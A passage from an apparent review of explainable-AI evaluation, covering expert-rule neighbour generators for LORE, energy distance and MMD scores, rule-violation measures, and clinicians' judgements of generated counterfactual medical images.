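The size of the advantage depends on how many such boats the researcher invents. If these boats make up 1% of the dataset, the minimum speed still predicts 99% of the answers. Synthetic cases would also weaken AXE's protection against the attack, since a model built to detect artificial queries might detect these too. A researcher could run AXE separately on the real and synthetic records and use any large difference between the scores to decide where to examine the model more closely.

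## Two case studies with neighbours built from expert rules

Automatic tests can compare an explanation with a model or a formula, but not with the way an expert reasons. Cappuccio and colleagues tried to produce explanations that experts would recognise. They left the explanation method unchanged and used expert knowledge to shape the model's features and the rules for generating synthetic neighbours. LORE then fitted a decision tree to the neighbours and extracted rules from it as usual. The researchers chose LORE partly because its software accepts an outside generator, whereas LIME's would have needed re-engineering.

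The researchers tested neighbours built from expert rules in two case studies, one on COVID-19 in Spain and one on fishing boats off north-west France. They judged how realistic the neighbours were by comparing them with the training data, assuming that neighbours which fit expert knowledge should also fit the data. If that were true, it would hardly matter whether an evaluator used expert knowledge or the training data as the standard. The results give several reasons to doubt this assumption.

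### COVID-19 levels in Spanish provinces

The Spanish data contain daily COVID-19 cases and daily trips in 52 provinces over 64 weeks. Cappuccio and colleagues smoothed the daily figures and gave each week one of four disease levels, from c1 (lowest) to c4, and one of four mobility levels, from m1 (very low) to m4 (normal). They joined consecutive weeks at the same level into an event. They then used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict an event's disease level from the six weeks before it. They chose six weeks because changes in mobility take about three weeks to affect recorded cases, and a trend takes three more weeks to become visible.

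The paper reports 12 weekly features plus the number of days since the pandemic began, but the example case has only 11 weekly features because it includes no disease level for the week just before the event. The example is set 63 weeks into the pandemic, in a province that had been at c3 for four weeks and then fell to c2, while mobility stayed at or near normal. All the rules extracted for this case predict c2.

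All the constraints in this study were soft. The experts' main observation was that disease and mobility usually change gradually, so a jump from the lowest level to the highest within a week should be rare. Cappuccio and colleagues estimated from the real records how often each level followed each other level, and put the results in two transition matrices, one for disease and one for mobility. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a week at level *i* is followed by a week at level *j*. The generator uses these probabilities to choose new values. If a jump from c1 to c4 had a probability of 0.001, the generator would produce it in about one of every 1,000 draws from c1.

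The expert contributed the idea of gradual change, but every probability came from the training data. If the records contained no jump from c1 to c4 in a single week, the generator would almost never produce one, even though an epidemiologist would accept that a new variant could cause it. The two matrices also treat disease and mobility separately, so they cannot represent the delayed effect of mobility on disease, which was the reason for using six weeks of history.

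### Fishing-vessel movements

The vessel data cover 71 fishing boats between October 2015 and March 2016. Cappuccio and colleagues cut each boat's track into three-hour episodes, with a new episode starting every hour. Nine features describe an episode:

- the minimum, first quartile, median and third quartile of the boat's speed
- the curvature of the graph of its distance from the starting point, which is low for straight movement and high for loops and turns
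- the trend in that distance, which shows whether the boat was moving away
- the size of the deviations from that trend, which are large for a zigzagging boat
- the minimum and maximum distance to the nearest port.

Domain experts labelled representative episodes as straight movement, curved movement, trawling, entering or leaving a port, manoeuvring near a port, or anchored. A random forest classified 98% of episodes correctly in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. That figure may overstate its accuracy, because consecutive episodes share two of their three hours, and a random split would often put nearly the same stretch of movement in both the training and test data.

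The generator enforces the order of the four speeds as a hard constraint. The experts could not state the other relationships precisely, so Cappuccio and colleagues learned them from the training data with six small decision trees, each of which separates one kind of movement from the other five. To invent neighbours, the generator works as follows:

1. Ask the random forest which kind of movement the case is.
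2. Take the small tree for that kind and follow the case's path through it.
3. Give the features on that path a higher probability of being changed.
4. Change some features, then correct or discard any record whose speeds are out of order.

The speed order is therefore the only rule in this generator that does not depend on the training data. The preference for certain features carries the risk described earlier for soft constraints. The six trees learn from the training labels, not the random forest's predictions, so they may omit a feature that the forest uses.

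Cappuccio and colleagues also made a version that combines these constraints with LORE's genetic search. They compared both versions with LORE's original search, with a random generator that changes each feature independently within its range, and with a baseline that takes the nearest real records from the training data.

### Language models as programmers

Few doctors or fisheries officers can program a generator, so Cappuccio and colleagues tested whether a language model could do it for them. In the COVID-19 study, they described the data to GPT-4o and explained that rising disease leads to restrictions, which later reduce it. GPT-4o wrote a program that altered cases according to observed transition frequencies. The first version produced too little variety, so they asked for more randomness and at least 15 neighbours at each predicted disease level. They then used the revised program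 to generate 100 neighbours for each of 15 real cases. On a two-dimensional map, most neighbours clustered around their original case, and the prediction model gave them varied predictions.

For the vessels, the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of rules, including the speed order, a top speed of about 22 knots and the claim that a boat can't go fast on a curvy track. The list also included the ranges of several features in the training data. Gemini wrote a program that changes the values of a case, pushes them towards the typical pattern of each kind of movement, and then corrects whatever breaks a rule. If a boat is both fast and turning sharply, for example, the program lowers the speed or straightens the track. The code needed only small changes to how it read and wrote data.

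Gemini's program was supposed to produce equal numbers of all six kinds of movement without access to the random forest. In a test with 12,000 neighbours, the random forest classified 712 as straight movement and 3,756 as manoeuvring near a port, when an even split would have been 2,000 of each kind. Cappuccio and colleagues judged the realism of these neighbours from plots of the features and did not report how many broke a rule.

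If a language model writes code to generate the neighbours, anyone who can program can read the rules in the code, correct them and run the program again. This is an advantage over LIME-LLM, in which the language model writes the neighbours itself. But someone does have to read the code, and Cappuccio and colleagues found that it could contain errors which a domain expert without programming skills might miss. They also had to reword informal knowledge before the language model could use it.

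### Energy distance and maximum mean discrepancy

To measure realism, Cappuccio and colleagues compared each neighbourhood with the whole training set, using two standard measures of the difference between distributions. Let *X* and *X′* be random training records, and *Y* and *Y′* random neighbours. The energy distance is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}|X-Y|-\mathbb{E}|X-X'|-\mathbb{E}|Y-Y'|$$

It compares the average gap between the two groups with the average gaps inside each group, and it is zero only if the distributions are the same.

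Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a similarity score *k*, called a kernel, in place of distance. A common choice is 1 for identical records and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,k(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,Y),\qquad k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{|a-b|^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The width *h* determines how far apart two records can be and still count as similar. Cappuccio and colleagues don't specify their kernel or its width.

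An example with one feature shows why a good neighbourhood can score badly. Suppose the training values follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two random training values differ by 1.13 on average. If the case to explain is at 0 and all its neighbours are very close to it, the neighbours hardly differ from one another. A training value lies 0.80 from a neighbour on average, so the energy distance is 2 × 0.80 − 1.13 − 0 = 0.47. For a case at 1.5, that average gap rises to 1.56, and the energy distance is 2 × 1.56 − 1.13 − 0 = 1.99. The table also gives the squared MMD with *h* = 1 and includes two neighbourhoods that ignore the case.

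| Neighbourhood | Energy distance | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh sample from the training distribution | 0 | 0 |
| All neighbours close to 0 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| All neighbours close to 1.5 | 1.99 | 0.77 |
| Bell curve around 0, ten times as wide as the training data | 3.63 | 0.45 |

Only a neighbourhood that isn't local gets a perfect score. Even if the neighbours near 1.5 were real records, they would still get 1.99, because the score depends on where the case lies and how closely the neighbours surround it. It would be fairer to compare the neighbours with the training records near the case. Cappuccio and colleagues make this point about their charts, but they still calculate the scores in their tables by comparing each neighbourhood with the full training set.

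The two measures also disagree about the very wide neighbourhood. Energy distance keeps growing as neighbours move further away, so it ranks the wide neighbourhood last. With MMD, a neighbour that is far from everything can't become less similar, and MMD penalises tightly packed neighbours because they resemble one another. It therefore ranks the wide neighbourhood above the one near 1.5, although most of the wide neighbourhood's values lie far outside the training data.

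### Scores for the neighbourhoods

Each generator made 2,000 neighbours per case. The table gives their average distance from the case, followed by their energy distance and MMD from the training data. Lower values mean the neighbours are closer.

| Generator | Vessels: distance / energy / MMD | COVID-19: distance / energy / MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 119.1 / 111.9 / 0.018 | 6.28 / 0.38 / 0.005 |
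| Nearest real records | 9.7 / 5.1 / none given | 6.28 / 0.00 / none given |
| Expert rules | 2.2 / 13.6 / 0.040 | 6.59 / 1.75 / 0.020 |
| LORE's genetic search | 6.0 / 12.9 / 0.058 | 6.74 / 3.22 / 0.034 |
| Genetic search with expert rules | 1.3 / 15.0 / 0.059 | 5.89 / 4.34 / 0.039 |
| Written by a language model | 11.9 / 8.1 / 0.008 | 6.49 / 2.02 / 0.025 |

Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that generators with domain knowledge produce neighbourhoods that are closer to the case and better aligned with the training data. The vessel results support the claim about closeness for the two generators with expert rules, whose neighbours were by far the closest. In the COVID-19 study, only the genetic search with expert rules produced neighbours closer to the case than those from the random generator.

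The claim about alignment has much less support. In the COVID-19 study, the random generator was closer to the training data than every other synthetic generator on both measures. Cappuccio and colleagues say that this study had no clear winner because the features have so few possible values. They also say the random generator's feature distributions are not aligned with the training data, which is hard to reconcile with its scores. For vessels, the random generator did far worse than the expert rules on energy distance but better on MMD. The same reversal occurred in the one-feature example, where a very wide neighbourhood beat a compact one on MMD but not on energy distance.

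The genetic search gives the cleanest comparison, because Cappuccio and colleagues ran it with and without the rules. In both studies, adding the rules brought the neighbours closer to the case but increased their energy distance to the training data, from 12.9 to 15.0 for vessels and from 3.22 to 4.34 for COVID-19. MMD rose too, although the change for vessels was well within the margin of error. We would expect this result from the one-feature example, since a tighter neighbourhood looks less like the whole dataset. Gemini's program came closest to the training data of all the synthetic vessel generators, probably in part because it was meant to cover all six kinds of movement and so spread its neighbours more widely.

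The vessel scores also have a scale problem, because the features were evidently not rescaled. Speeds reach about 22 knots, so even if all four speeds differed by that much, they would add only 44 to the distance between two records. Most of the random generator's average distance of 119 must come from the maximum distance to port, the only feature with large enough values. The energy distance for vessels therefore mostly reflects how far the boats were from port, and it would barely change if records slightly violated the speed order.

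A low energy distance can mean a lack of locality, as the scores for the real records confirm. In the COVID-19 study, their energy distance is exactly zero. Cappuccio and colleagues mention that the dataset had too few records to fill a neighbourhood of the usual size, so the baseline probably returned the whole dataset. For vessels, they attribute the missing MMD to the real neighbours and the training data having identical distributions, but the energy distance of 5.1 rules that out.

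According to the paper, statistical tests rejected in all cases the hypothesis that the neighbourhoods and the training data had the same distribution. That can't be true of the COVID-19 baseline if its distance was really zero. For the other generators, rejection was almost certain, because a local neighbourhood is meant to differ from the full dataset and 2,000 neighbours are enough to detect small differences. The tests therefore show that matching the whole training set is the wrong requirement for a local explanation, not that expert knowledge and the training data conflict.

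### Rules and tree sizes

Cappuccio and colleagues next compared the rules that LORE extracted from each neighbourhood. They describe the rules from the expert-rule generator as more concise and more meaningful, and those from real records as long-winded. For COVID-19, they report that the expert-rule and GPT-4o generators led to the shortest rules. Readers can check these claims against the published rules and tree sizes for the example cases.

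| Generator | Leaves, vessel tree | Leaves, COVID-19 tree | Maximum depth, COVID-19 tree | Conditions in the printed COVID-19 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 153 | 136 | 15 | 9 |
| Nearest real records | 59 | 60 | 13 | 5 |
| Expert rules | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| LORE's genetic search | 39 | 36 | 12 | 8 |
| Genetic search with expert rules | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Written by a language model | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 |

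The printed COVID-19 rules contradict the description. The real records produced the shortest rule, with five conditions, and GPT-4o's generator produced the longest, with ten. After merging conditions that concern the same feature, the real records still have the shortest rule (four features) and GPT-4o's generator the longest (eight).

The printed rules also can't come from the trees in the table. A rule has one condition for each step along a path through the tree, so it can't have more conditions than the tree's maximum depth. The expert-rule tree for COVID-19 has a depth of one, but its rule has eight conditions. The rules for GPT-4o's generator and for the genetic search with expert rules are also too long for their trees. Perhaps the rules and the tree sizes come from different runs. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the COVID-19 study is not evidence that expert rules make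 explanations shorter.

For vessels, the tree sizes support the claim of simplicity, but a small tree isn't necessarily a good explanation. The expert-rule generator stays very close to the case and mostly varies a few chosen features, so its neighbours may give the tree little to distinguish. If 95% of the neighbours receive the same prediction, a single-leaf tree will match the predictions 95% of the time without explaining anything. Cappuccio and colleagues don't report how well any of the trees matched the random forest, so readers can't tell whether the three-leaf vessel tree is an accurate summary or an oversimplification.

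They set out the rules side by side for expert evaluation, but the paper doesn't give the number of experts, a rating scale or any measure of agreement between them. It reports only the researchers' own judgement, which was that the rules from every generator were often inadequate. Their example is a rule that predicts disease level c3 if the level was not c3 two weeks earlier and not c4 six weeks earlier. An epidemiologist would expect an account of how the epidemic developed, but this rule gives only two levels that the province did not have at those times.

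Coding the disease levels as numbers from one to four may be a simple fix for part of that problem. The levels have an order, but the tree seems to treat them as unrelated categories, so it has to use conditions such as "not c3" and "not c4" where a person would say "c2 or lower". Numeric levels would let the tree use such limits directly, whichever generator made the neighbours.

Another rule from the COVID-19 study would probably puzzle an expert however it was written. For the example case, the genetic search with expert rules produced a counterfactual in which the predicted level rises from c2 to c3 if mobility was below normal both one week and three weeks earlier. As a causal claim, this would mean that people who travel less catch more COVID-19. It makes more sense as a pattern in the data, since governments restrict movement when an epidemic worsens. The rule may describe the random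 forest accurately, and every value in it is possible, so better neighbours wouldn't remove the conflict with what epidemiologists know.

Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that putting domain knowledge into synthetic data is "necessary but insufficient" for explanations that match human reasoning. They have reasonable evidence that it is insufficient, because they had expected better neighbours to give better explanations and reported that this did not happen. The study can't show that it is necessary, because no generator produced satisfactory rules and so there was no success to attribute to domain knowledge.

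They blame LORE, which they say treats features as independent and looks for the fewest conditions that separate the predictions. This is plausible, but they tested no other explanation method on the same neighbours. They suggest that a language model could add context and causal relationships to the rules afterwards. That might well make explanations more convincing to experts, but it could also hide what the random forest does, because the added reasoning would come from the expert or the language model.

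The study also doesn't show whether expert rules could replace the training data as a standard, because it didn't separate the two. The transition matrices, the six small trees and many of the limits given to Gemini came from the training data. A test would need cases that experts find plausible but that are missing from the training data, such as a sudden outbreak in a quiet province.

### Counting broken rules

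A direct way to check neighbours against domain knowledge is to count how many break a rule. Stoian, Dyrmishi and colleagues define three measures of rule violations in *How Realistic Is Your Synthetic Data?* (2024). The constraint violation rate is the percentage of synthetic records that break at least one rule. Constraint violation coverage is the percentage of rules that at least one record breaks. Samplewise constraint violation coverage is the average percentage of rules that each record breaks.

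The speed order consists of three rules, one for each consecutive pair of speeds. Suppose 10 of 100 neighbours have a median below the first quartile and no other fault. The violation rate is then 10%, the coverage is 33% because these neighbours violate one of the three rules, and the samplewise coverage is 3.3%. None of these calculations needs the training data, the model or a kernel.

The violation rate would probably reverse the vessel study's ranking by MMD. The expert-rule generator corrects or discards every record with speeds out of order, so it would score zero. The generator that draws each speed at random from its full range had the better MMD, but would probably score above 90%.

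Stoian and colleagues measured the violation rate for five neural networks that learn to imitate tabular data, using six real datasets with between 4 and 31 known rules each. In 16 of the 30 combinations of network and dataset, more than half of the synthetic records broke at least one rule. On one medical dataset, four of the five networks had violation rates above 95%. One of that dataset's rules was that a patient's maximum haemoglobin level can't be lower than the minimum. The rates aren't comparable across datasets, because a record has more chances to fail when there are more rules, but they show that a generator trained to match the data may not learn even simple rules.

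To prevent violations, they added a final layer to each network that corrects the features one at a time. For each feature, the layer calculates the limits implied by the values already set and moves the new value to the nearest limit if it lies outside them. In the earlier trawling record, a new median of 2.30 knots would become 2.37, the same as the first quartile. The violation rate fell to zero for every network and dataset, with almost no extra computing time.

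But the corrected records were still easy to tell from real ones. When Stoian and colleagues trained classifiers to do this, the average ROC-AUC stayed between 0.90 and 0.94, where 0.5 would mean guessing. A generator can therefore break the rules while imitating the training data, and correcting its records to obey the rules doesn't necessarily make them resemble that data. This is stronger evidence against treating the two standards as equivalent than the vessel or COVID-19 studies provide, because Stoian and colleagues measured rule-breaking and resemblance separately.

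Violation counts depend on the quality of the rules. For a dataset of house sales, *Beyond the convexity assumption* (2025) uses the rule that a house in the US zip codes 98004 or 98005 must cost more than $400,000. That may have been true of every recorded sale, but a derelict house there could sell for less. Although the rule looks like domain knowledge, counting such a sale as a violation would judge it by the recorded data rather than by what is plausible.

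The same difficulty affects *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026), which expresses each rule as a combination that must not occur, such as a person under 17 with a doctorate. Some rules compare two records. For example, a home with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another of the same type can't have a smaller floor area.

They tested DiCE, a popular tool that generates several varied counterfactuals for each case. Between 55.9% and 100% of its counterfactuals broke at least one rule, depending on the dataset. On census data, they also tested four methods designed to produce plausible counterfactuals, including two that learn the data distribution with a neural network. Every counterfactual from these methods broke at least one of the six rules, and on average they broke about four. The four methods together found only 30 counterfactuals,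 so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the result agrees with what Stoian and colleagues found for whole datasets.

In the DiCE test on homes in New York, Asael and colleagues report that 97.1% of the counterfactuals broke at least one rule and that the average number of broken rules was 0.71. One of these figures must be wrong, because if 97.1% broke at least one rule, the average would have to be at least 0.97.

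A larger concern is that Asael and colleagues wrote only some of the rules by hand. A program found most of them by searching the data for combinations that never occur. In their main example, DiCE suggests that a Manhattan flat with one bedroom and one bathroom would be worth over $1 million if it had 1,750 square feet. The rules reject this flat because the data contain homes with more bedrooms and bathrooms in less space, one of only 704 square feet. But a one-bedroom flat can have 1,750 square feet. Asael and colleagues' own method instead proposes a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 1,568 square feet. This passes every rule, but an estate agent would find it much more surprising than the flat DiCE suggested.

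Asael and colleagues argue that overly specific rules narrow the choice but never admit an invalid case. But such rules can also exclude possible cases, such as the spacious one-bedroom flat. The guarantee against invalid cases also depends on clean data, because the program keeps only rules that every record obeys. If the records include a moored tanker travelling at 102 knots, the program can't find a rule that excludes that speed.

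Methods that enforce rules often do worse on other measures. Asael and colleagues found that their counterfactuals were usually further from the original case than DiCE's, by less than 10% on two datasets and by up to about 31% on a third. In a test of *PACE* on 1,000 cases, methods without rules changed the model's prediction more often than *PACE* did, but their counterfactuals frequently broke the rules that *PACE* enforces. A method that can break the rules has more ways to change a prediction, so its higher success rate doesn't make its explanations better for experts.

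Many recent methods still judge realism by the data even when they let experts set constraints. Markou's 2026 method, *FCx*, takes hard constraints from domain experts, infers soft constraints from the dataset and favours counterfactuals in regions where the data is dense. According to *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025), counterfactual methods typically don't let experts work on the constraints.

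Violation counts are also uninformative about a generator that enforces the same rules, because its count is zero by design. Evaluators could avoid this by withholding some of the experts' rules from the generator and testing only on those. For the vessels, they could give the generator the speed order and the port distances but not the rule about fast boats on curved tracks. If the generated neighbours still rarely broke that rule, this would be evidence that the generator had captured something about how boats move. An expert would still have to check the few violations, because a real manoeuvre might break the rule.

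## Studies in which clinicians judged generated images

An expert can write down that a boat's median speed is never below its first quartile, but nobody has a comparable list of rules for the pixels of a skin photograph. Researchers who work with medical images therefore usually rely on a generative model trained on real scans to make plausible images, and then ask clinicians to judge them. Some studies test whether a generated image looks real, others test whether the change in it makes medical sense, and a few try to find out what a classifier is using. A good result on one of these questions is weak evidence about the others.

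### How a generative model alters a scan

A counterfactual image has to change the classifier's prediction, but it should still look like a scan and stay close enough to the original for a viewer to see what changed. Editing the image using only the classifier rarely achieves this, because tiny changes to many pixels can flip the prediction without any visible difference. The generative model is meant to keep the image realistic.

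Most recent methods use a diffusion model. Researchers add random noise to real images in many small steps until only noise is left, and train a neural network to reverse each step. The trained network can then turn fresh noise into new images that resemble its training data.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, applied this to fundus photographs, which show the back of the eye. They wanted to turn a healthy eye into one with diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes), and the reverse. Their method works as follows:

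1. Add noise to the photograph, but stop before the original disappears completely.
2. Let the diffusion model propose a slightly cleaner image.
3. Calculate which pixel changes would raise the classifier's score for the target class, and shift the proposal in that direction. This step is called classifier guidance.
4. Pull the proposal back towards the original photograph.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the noise is gone.

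In simplified form, one pass through steps 2 to 4 is

$$x_{t-1}=\mu(x_t)+\Sigma\,\bigl[\,w\,\nabla\log p(k\mid\hat x_0)-\lambda\,\nabla d(\hat x_0,x_0)\bigr]+\text{noise}$$

Here *x*₀ is the original photograph, *x*ₜ is the noisy image at step *t*, and *x̂*₀ is the current estimate of the clean result. The diffusion model supplies the proposal μ and the variance Σ, *p* is the classifier's probability for the target class *k*, and *d* is a distance. The weights *w* and λ determine how strongly the classifier and the original photograph influence the result.

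Choosing λ requires a compromise between changing the prediction and preserving the rest of the image. At 0.7, 27% of the attempts to make a diseased eye look healthy failed to change the prediction. At 0.3 only 6% failed, but at 0.2 the method also redrew much of the pattern of blood vessels. Ilanchezian and colleagues chose 0.5 by looking at the images, and 14% of these attempts failed at that value.

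When the ordinary classifier guided the process alone, the lesions it added to healthy eyes were hardly noticeable. The researchers therefore also trained a second classifier to resist tiny misleading changes to an image. It was less accurate (74% balanced accuracy, against 81%) but produced clearly visible lesions. The final method follows the second classifier's directions only within a fixed angle of the first's. This makes better pictures, but some of what the clinicians saw came from a classifier other than the one the images were meant to explain.

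MoPaDi, a method for microscope images of tumours, makes its changes in a different place. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, cut each slide into small squares called tiles. An encoder compresses a tile into a list *z* of 512 numbers, and a diffusion model rebuilds the tile from that list and a noise pattern that holds the remaining detail. The classifier works from the 512 numbers. To alter a tile, MoPaDi replaces *z* with

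$$\hat z=z+\alpha\,s\,d$$

where *d* is the direction that raises the classifier's score for the target class, *s* is a fixed scale and α sets the size of the change. The noise pattern stays the same, which helps to preserve details that have nothing to do with the change. By raising α in steps, Žigutytė and colleagues obtain a sequence of images that runs from the original to the counterfactual.

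MoPaDi explains classifiers that take its encoder's output as input, so a hospital couldn't use it in this form to examine a product it had already bought.

### Does the image look real?

An older study shows how much the results of a realism test can depend on who takes it. In *Exploring Healthy Retinal Aging with Deep Learning*, Menten, Holland and colleagues (2023) used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network makes images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. The GAN altered optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show cross-sections of the retina, to show how the same eye might look at another age or in a person of the opposite sex. The user chose the age and sex, so there was no disease classifier to explain.

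The table compares this study's realism test with those of the two diffusion methods.

| Images | Raters | Task | Correct by guessing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCT scans, age or sex altered (2023) | 5 ophthalmologists | Sort 50 real and 50 generated scans | 50% | 76.6% correct |
| Fundus photographs (2025) | 6 ophthalmologists, 4 AI researchers | Find the generated image among three | 33.3% | 36.3% correct |
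| OCT scans, disease altered (2025) | 6 ophthalmologists, 4 AI researchers | Find the generated image among three | 33.3% | Ophthalmologists above chance for every class |
| Tumour tiles (2026) | 3 pathologists, 1 trainee | Sort 150 real and 150 generated tiles | 50% | 58.3% of generated tiles identified |

The raters in the 2023 study averaged 76.6%, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 98% and 94%, so the other three must have averaged about 64%. Those two looked at the background of the scans, and at signs of disease and shadows cast by blood vessels, which appeared mostly in real scans. Menten and colleagues had excluded people who reported serious eye disease, so their GAN had few examples of disease to learn from. All five raters found the layers of the retina, which were the subject of the study, highly realistic. A generated scan can therefore fail this kind of test because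 of regions that hardly matter to the medical question. The five raters also co-wrote the paper and may have known more about the images than other ophthalmologists would.

In each trial, Ilanchezian and colleagues showed participants three fundus photographs for up to 20 seconds, two real and one generated, all healthy or all diseased. If participants recognised the generated photograph in a share *p* of the trials and guessed in the rest, they would be right in *p* + (1 − *p*)/3 of the trials. A score of 36.3% implies that *p* was about 4%, and the top of the confidence interval, 41.1%, implies about 12%. The conclusion is therefore fair, though "indistinguishable" is slightly too strong. The participants were clearly capable of the task, since the ophthalmologists found 90% of the images made by an older method without a diffusion model, and the AI researchers found 81%.

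The same method did worse on OCT scans. When it had altered a diseased scan to look healthy, the ophthalmologists identified the generated image 66.7% of the time, so by the same reasoning they recognised half of these images. The method filled cavities in the retina with the right texture but did not restore the normal thickness of the layers, which is a more serious fault than an odd background because thickness matters for diagnosis. It also drew drusen, which are deposits under the retina, as suspiciously perfect waves. Early retinopathy appears in a fundus photograph as small, separate spots, whereas these OCT changes affected the structure of the whole retina.

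Žigutytė and colleagues emphasise that raters mistook 41.7% of the generated tumour tiles for real ones, but random guessing would have given 50%. The raters did better on real tiles than on generated ones, so their overall accuracy was above 58%. The generated images were often convincing, but pathologists could tell some of them from real tissue.

In a similar study, *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (October 2026), Garcia, Mourão and colleagues trained a diffusion model on healthy mammograms and used it to erase lesions. The model repaints only the inside of a box marking the lesion, so the rest of the breast can't change. A radiologist with more than 35 years of experience rated 70 altered and 30 real healthy mammograms without knowing which were which. The altered ones scored slightly lower for realism, but the real ones often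 received only two or three points out of five, which raises a doubt about using real images as the standard. The radiologist complained of low contrast, unrealistic soft tissue and mammograms that cut off part of the breast.

Like the moored tankers with a recorded speed of 102 knots, these real mammograms are part of the data but look wrong to an expert. A generator that copied their faults would match the training distribution more closely, but the radiologist would find its images less credible. In a second test, six radiologists rated 100 altered images, with two or three ratings for each. The ratings tended to fall as the erased area grew.

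### Does the change make medical sense?

A convincing image may show something that doesn't correspond to any disease. *When expertise fails*, a 2026 study of AI-generated images of the skin condition vitiligo, notes that the field has no standard benchmark for separating biologically valid images from merely plausible ones, so researchers have to design their own tests.

Ilanchezian and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to grade 20 real and 20 generated fundus photographs for retinopathy serious enough to refer. Half of each group were meant to show healthy eyes. If the added lesions were meaningless or the method had failed to remove the old ones, the ophthalmologists should have done worse on the generated photographs. They graded 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones correctly.

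The study was too small to show that accuracy was equivalent on real and generated photographs. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.41 to 1.65, so if accuracy on real photographs was 81%, accuracy on generated ones could plausibly have been anywhere from about 64% to 88%. Ilanchezian and colleagues also used only generated photographs that more than five participants had taken for real in the earlier test, so the result applies to their most convincing images. However, the real group included a few severe cases, which are easier to grade, and this somewhat biased the comparison against the generated group.

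Žigutytė and colleagues asked three board-certified pathologists to look at sequences of four or five images and tick the features they saw in the original and in the final counterfactual. There were 52 sequences for microsatellite instability (a pattern of errors in short, repetitive stretches of DNA that some colorectal tumours have), 30 for normal versus tumour tissue and 32 for two types of lung cancer. A trainee also rated the normal-versus-tumour sequences.

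Most of the changes matched textbook descriptions. When MoPaDi changed images of tumour into images of normal tissue, abnormal nuclei and disorganised growth disappeared, and cells resembling mucus-producing goblet cells appeared. Changes towards high microsatellite instability broke up the glands, made the growth more solid and added mucus, all of which earlier research had linked to the condition. In the lung images, changes from squamous cell carcinoma to adenocarcinoma produced glands and reduced signs of keratin. Two raters reviewed 16 examples each for breast and liver cancer without a checklist and also found recognisable differences between the types.

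This is better evidence than a realism score that the images make medical sense, but the survey made agreement fairly easy. The pathologists knew which image was the original, and a feature counted as present if at least one rater ticked it. The checklist consisted of tissue features, so raters had no obvious way to record an odd shift in colour. The classifier for microsatellite instability was also mediocre, with an ROC-AUC of 0.73 in cross-validation, and images can match textbook descriptions even if the classifier behind them is often wrong.

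### Does it show what the classifier uses?

An audit of skin-cancer classifiers came closest to answering this question. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues released it as a preprint in May 2023, titled *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and published the journal version that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. They examined five classifiers, including two from smartphone apps, on telling melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. They used ordinary photographs and dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument.

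DeGrave and colleagues trained a separate GAN for each classifier and each kind of image, ten in all. Each GAN made two versions of a photograph, one that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Comparing two generated images has an advantage over comparing a generated image with its original, because any general fault of the GAN should appear in both. The earlier technique they adapted could alter features irrelevant to the classifier, so they trained their GANs to change a feature only if doing so changed the classifier's output.

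Two dermatologists then reviewed thousands of these images independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for every classifier, and it usually went with a malignant prediction, as a dermatologist would expect. Some classifiers also responded to irregular pigment networks, the number of colours in the lesion or a bluish-white veil, all of which dermatologists also use.

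But the dermatologists also noticed changes in hair and in the texture and pinkness of the surrounding skin. For one classifier, they noted that pinkness changed in the same direction in 42% of the dermoscopic pairs. The pinkness often covered the whole picture evenly, which suggested lighting or camera settings rather than inflammation.

DeGrave and colleagues also tested that idea by shifting the colours of 20,260 dermoscopic images by computer and rerunning the classifiers. As the images became pinker, the output of the classifier DeepDerm moved towards benign, by as much as 0.17, while that of the smartphone app Scanoma moved towards malignant. This is the strongest evidence in the study, because only the colour changed and no GAN was involved. They couldn't repeat the check for most other features, since no existing tool could reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment network without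 changing anything else.

Žigutytė and colleagues separated colour from structure in a similar way. Pathologists stain tissue to make cells visible, and the colours vary between laboratories. Many MoPaDi counterfactuals changed both colour and structure, so the researchers made two mixed versions of each tile, one with the original structure and the new colours, and one with the new structure and the original colours. They then used Shapley values to divide the change in the classifier's score between colour and structure.

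In changes towards high microsatellite instability, the median contribution was 7.4 for structure and 1.1 for stain. These figures are approximate because the computer separates structure from stain imperfectly. The stain's smaller effect isn't trivial, because the scores are logits and a rise of 1.1 would triple the odds if the score for the other class stayed the same. The mixed tiles are also a rare example of spliced inputs that an expert can accept, because almost any tissue could have been stained differently at another laboratory.

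Žigutytė and colleagues also tested the counterfactuals on three independent classifiers, whose predictions moved in the intended direction too. That makes it less likely that the changes were meaningless noise, but the three classifiers were trained on the same slides and could share the same flaws. An explanation can also be true without such agreement, because a counterfactual may expose a quirk of one classifier that the others don't have.

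### What the generator leaves out and what it adds

A generator can only produce what it has learned, usually from the same data as the classifier. Ilanchezian and colleagues' main training set had 46,921 fundus photographs, but only 480 (about 1%) showed severe or proliferative retinopathy. Adding photographs from two other collections raised the share to about 4% in the diffusion model's training data, but not in the classifiers'. When the target was severe or proliferative disease, the method usually produced a few scattered haemorrhages. It generally left out the heavier bleeding and the scars from laser treatment that real photographs of these stages can show, and the classifier gave the intended stage a probability below 0.25 in these images.

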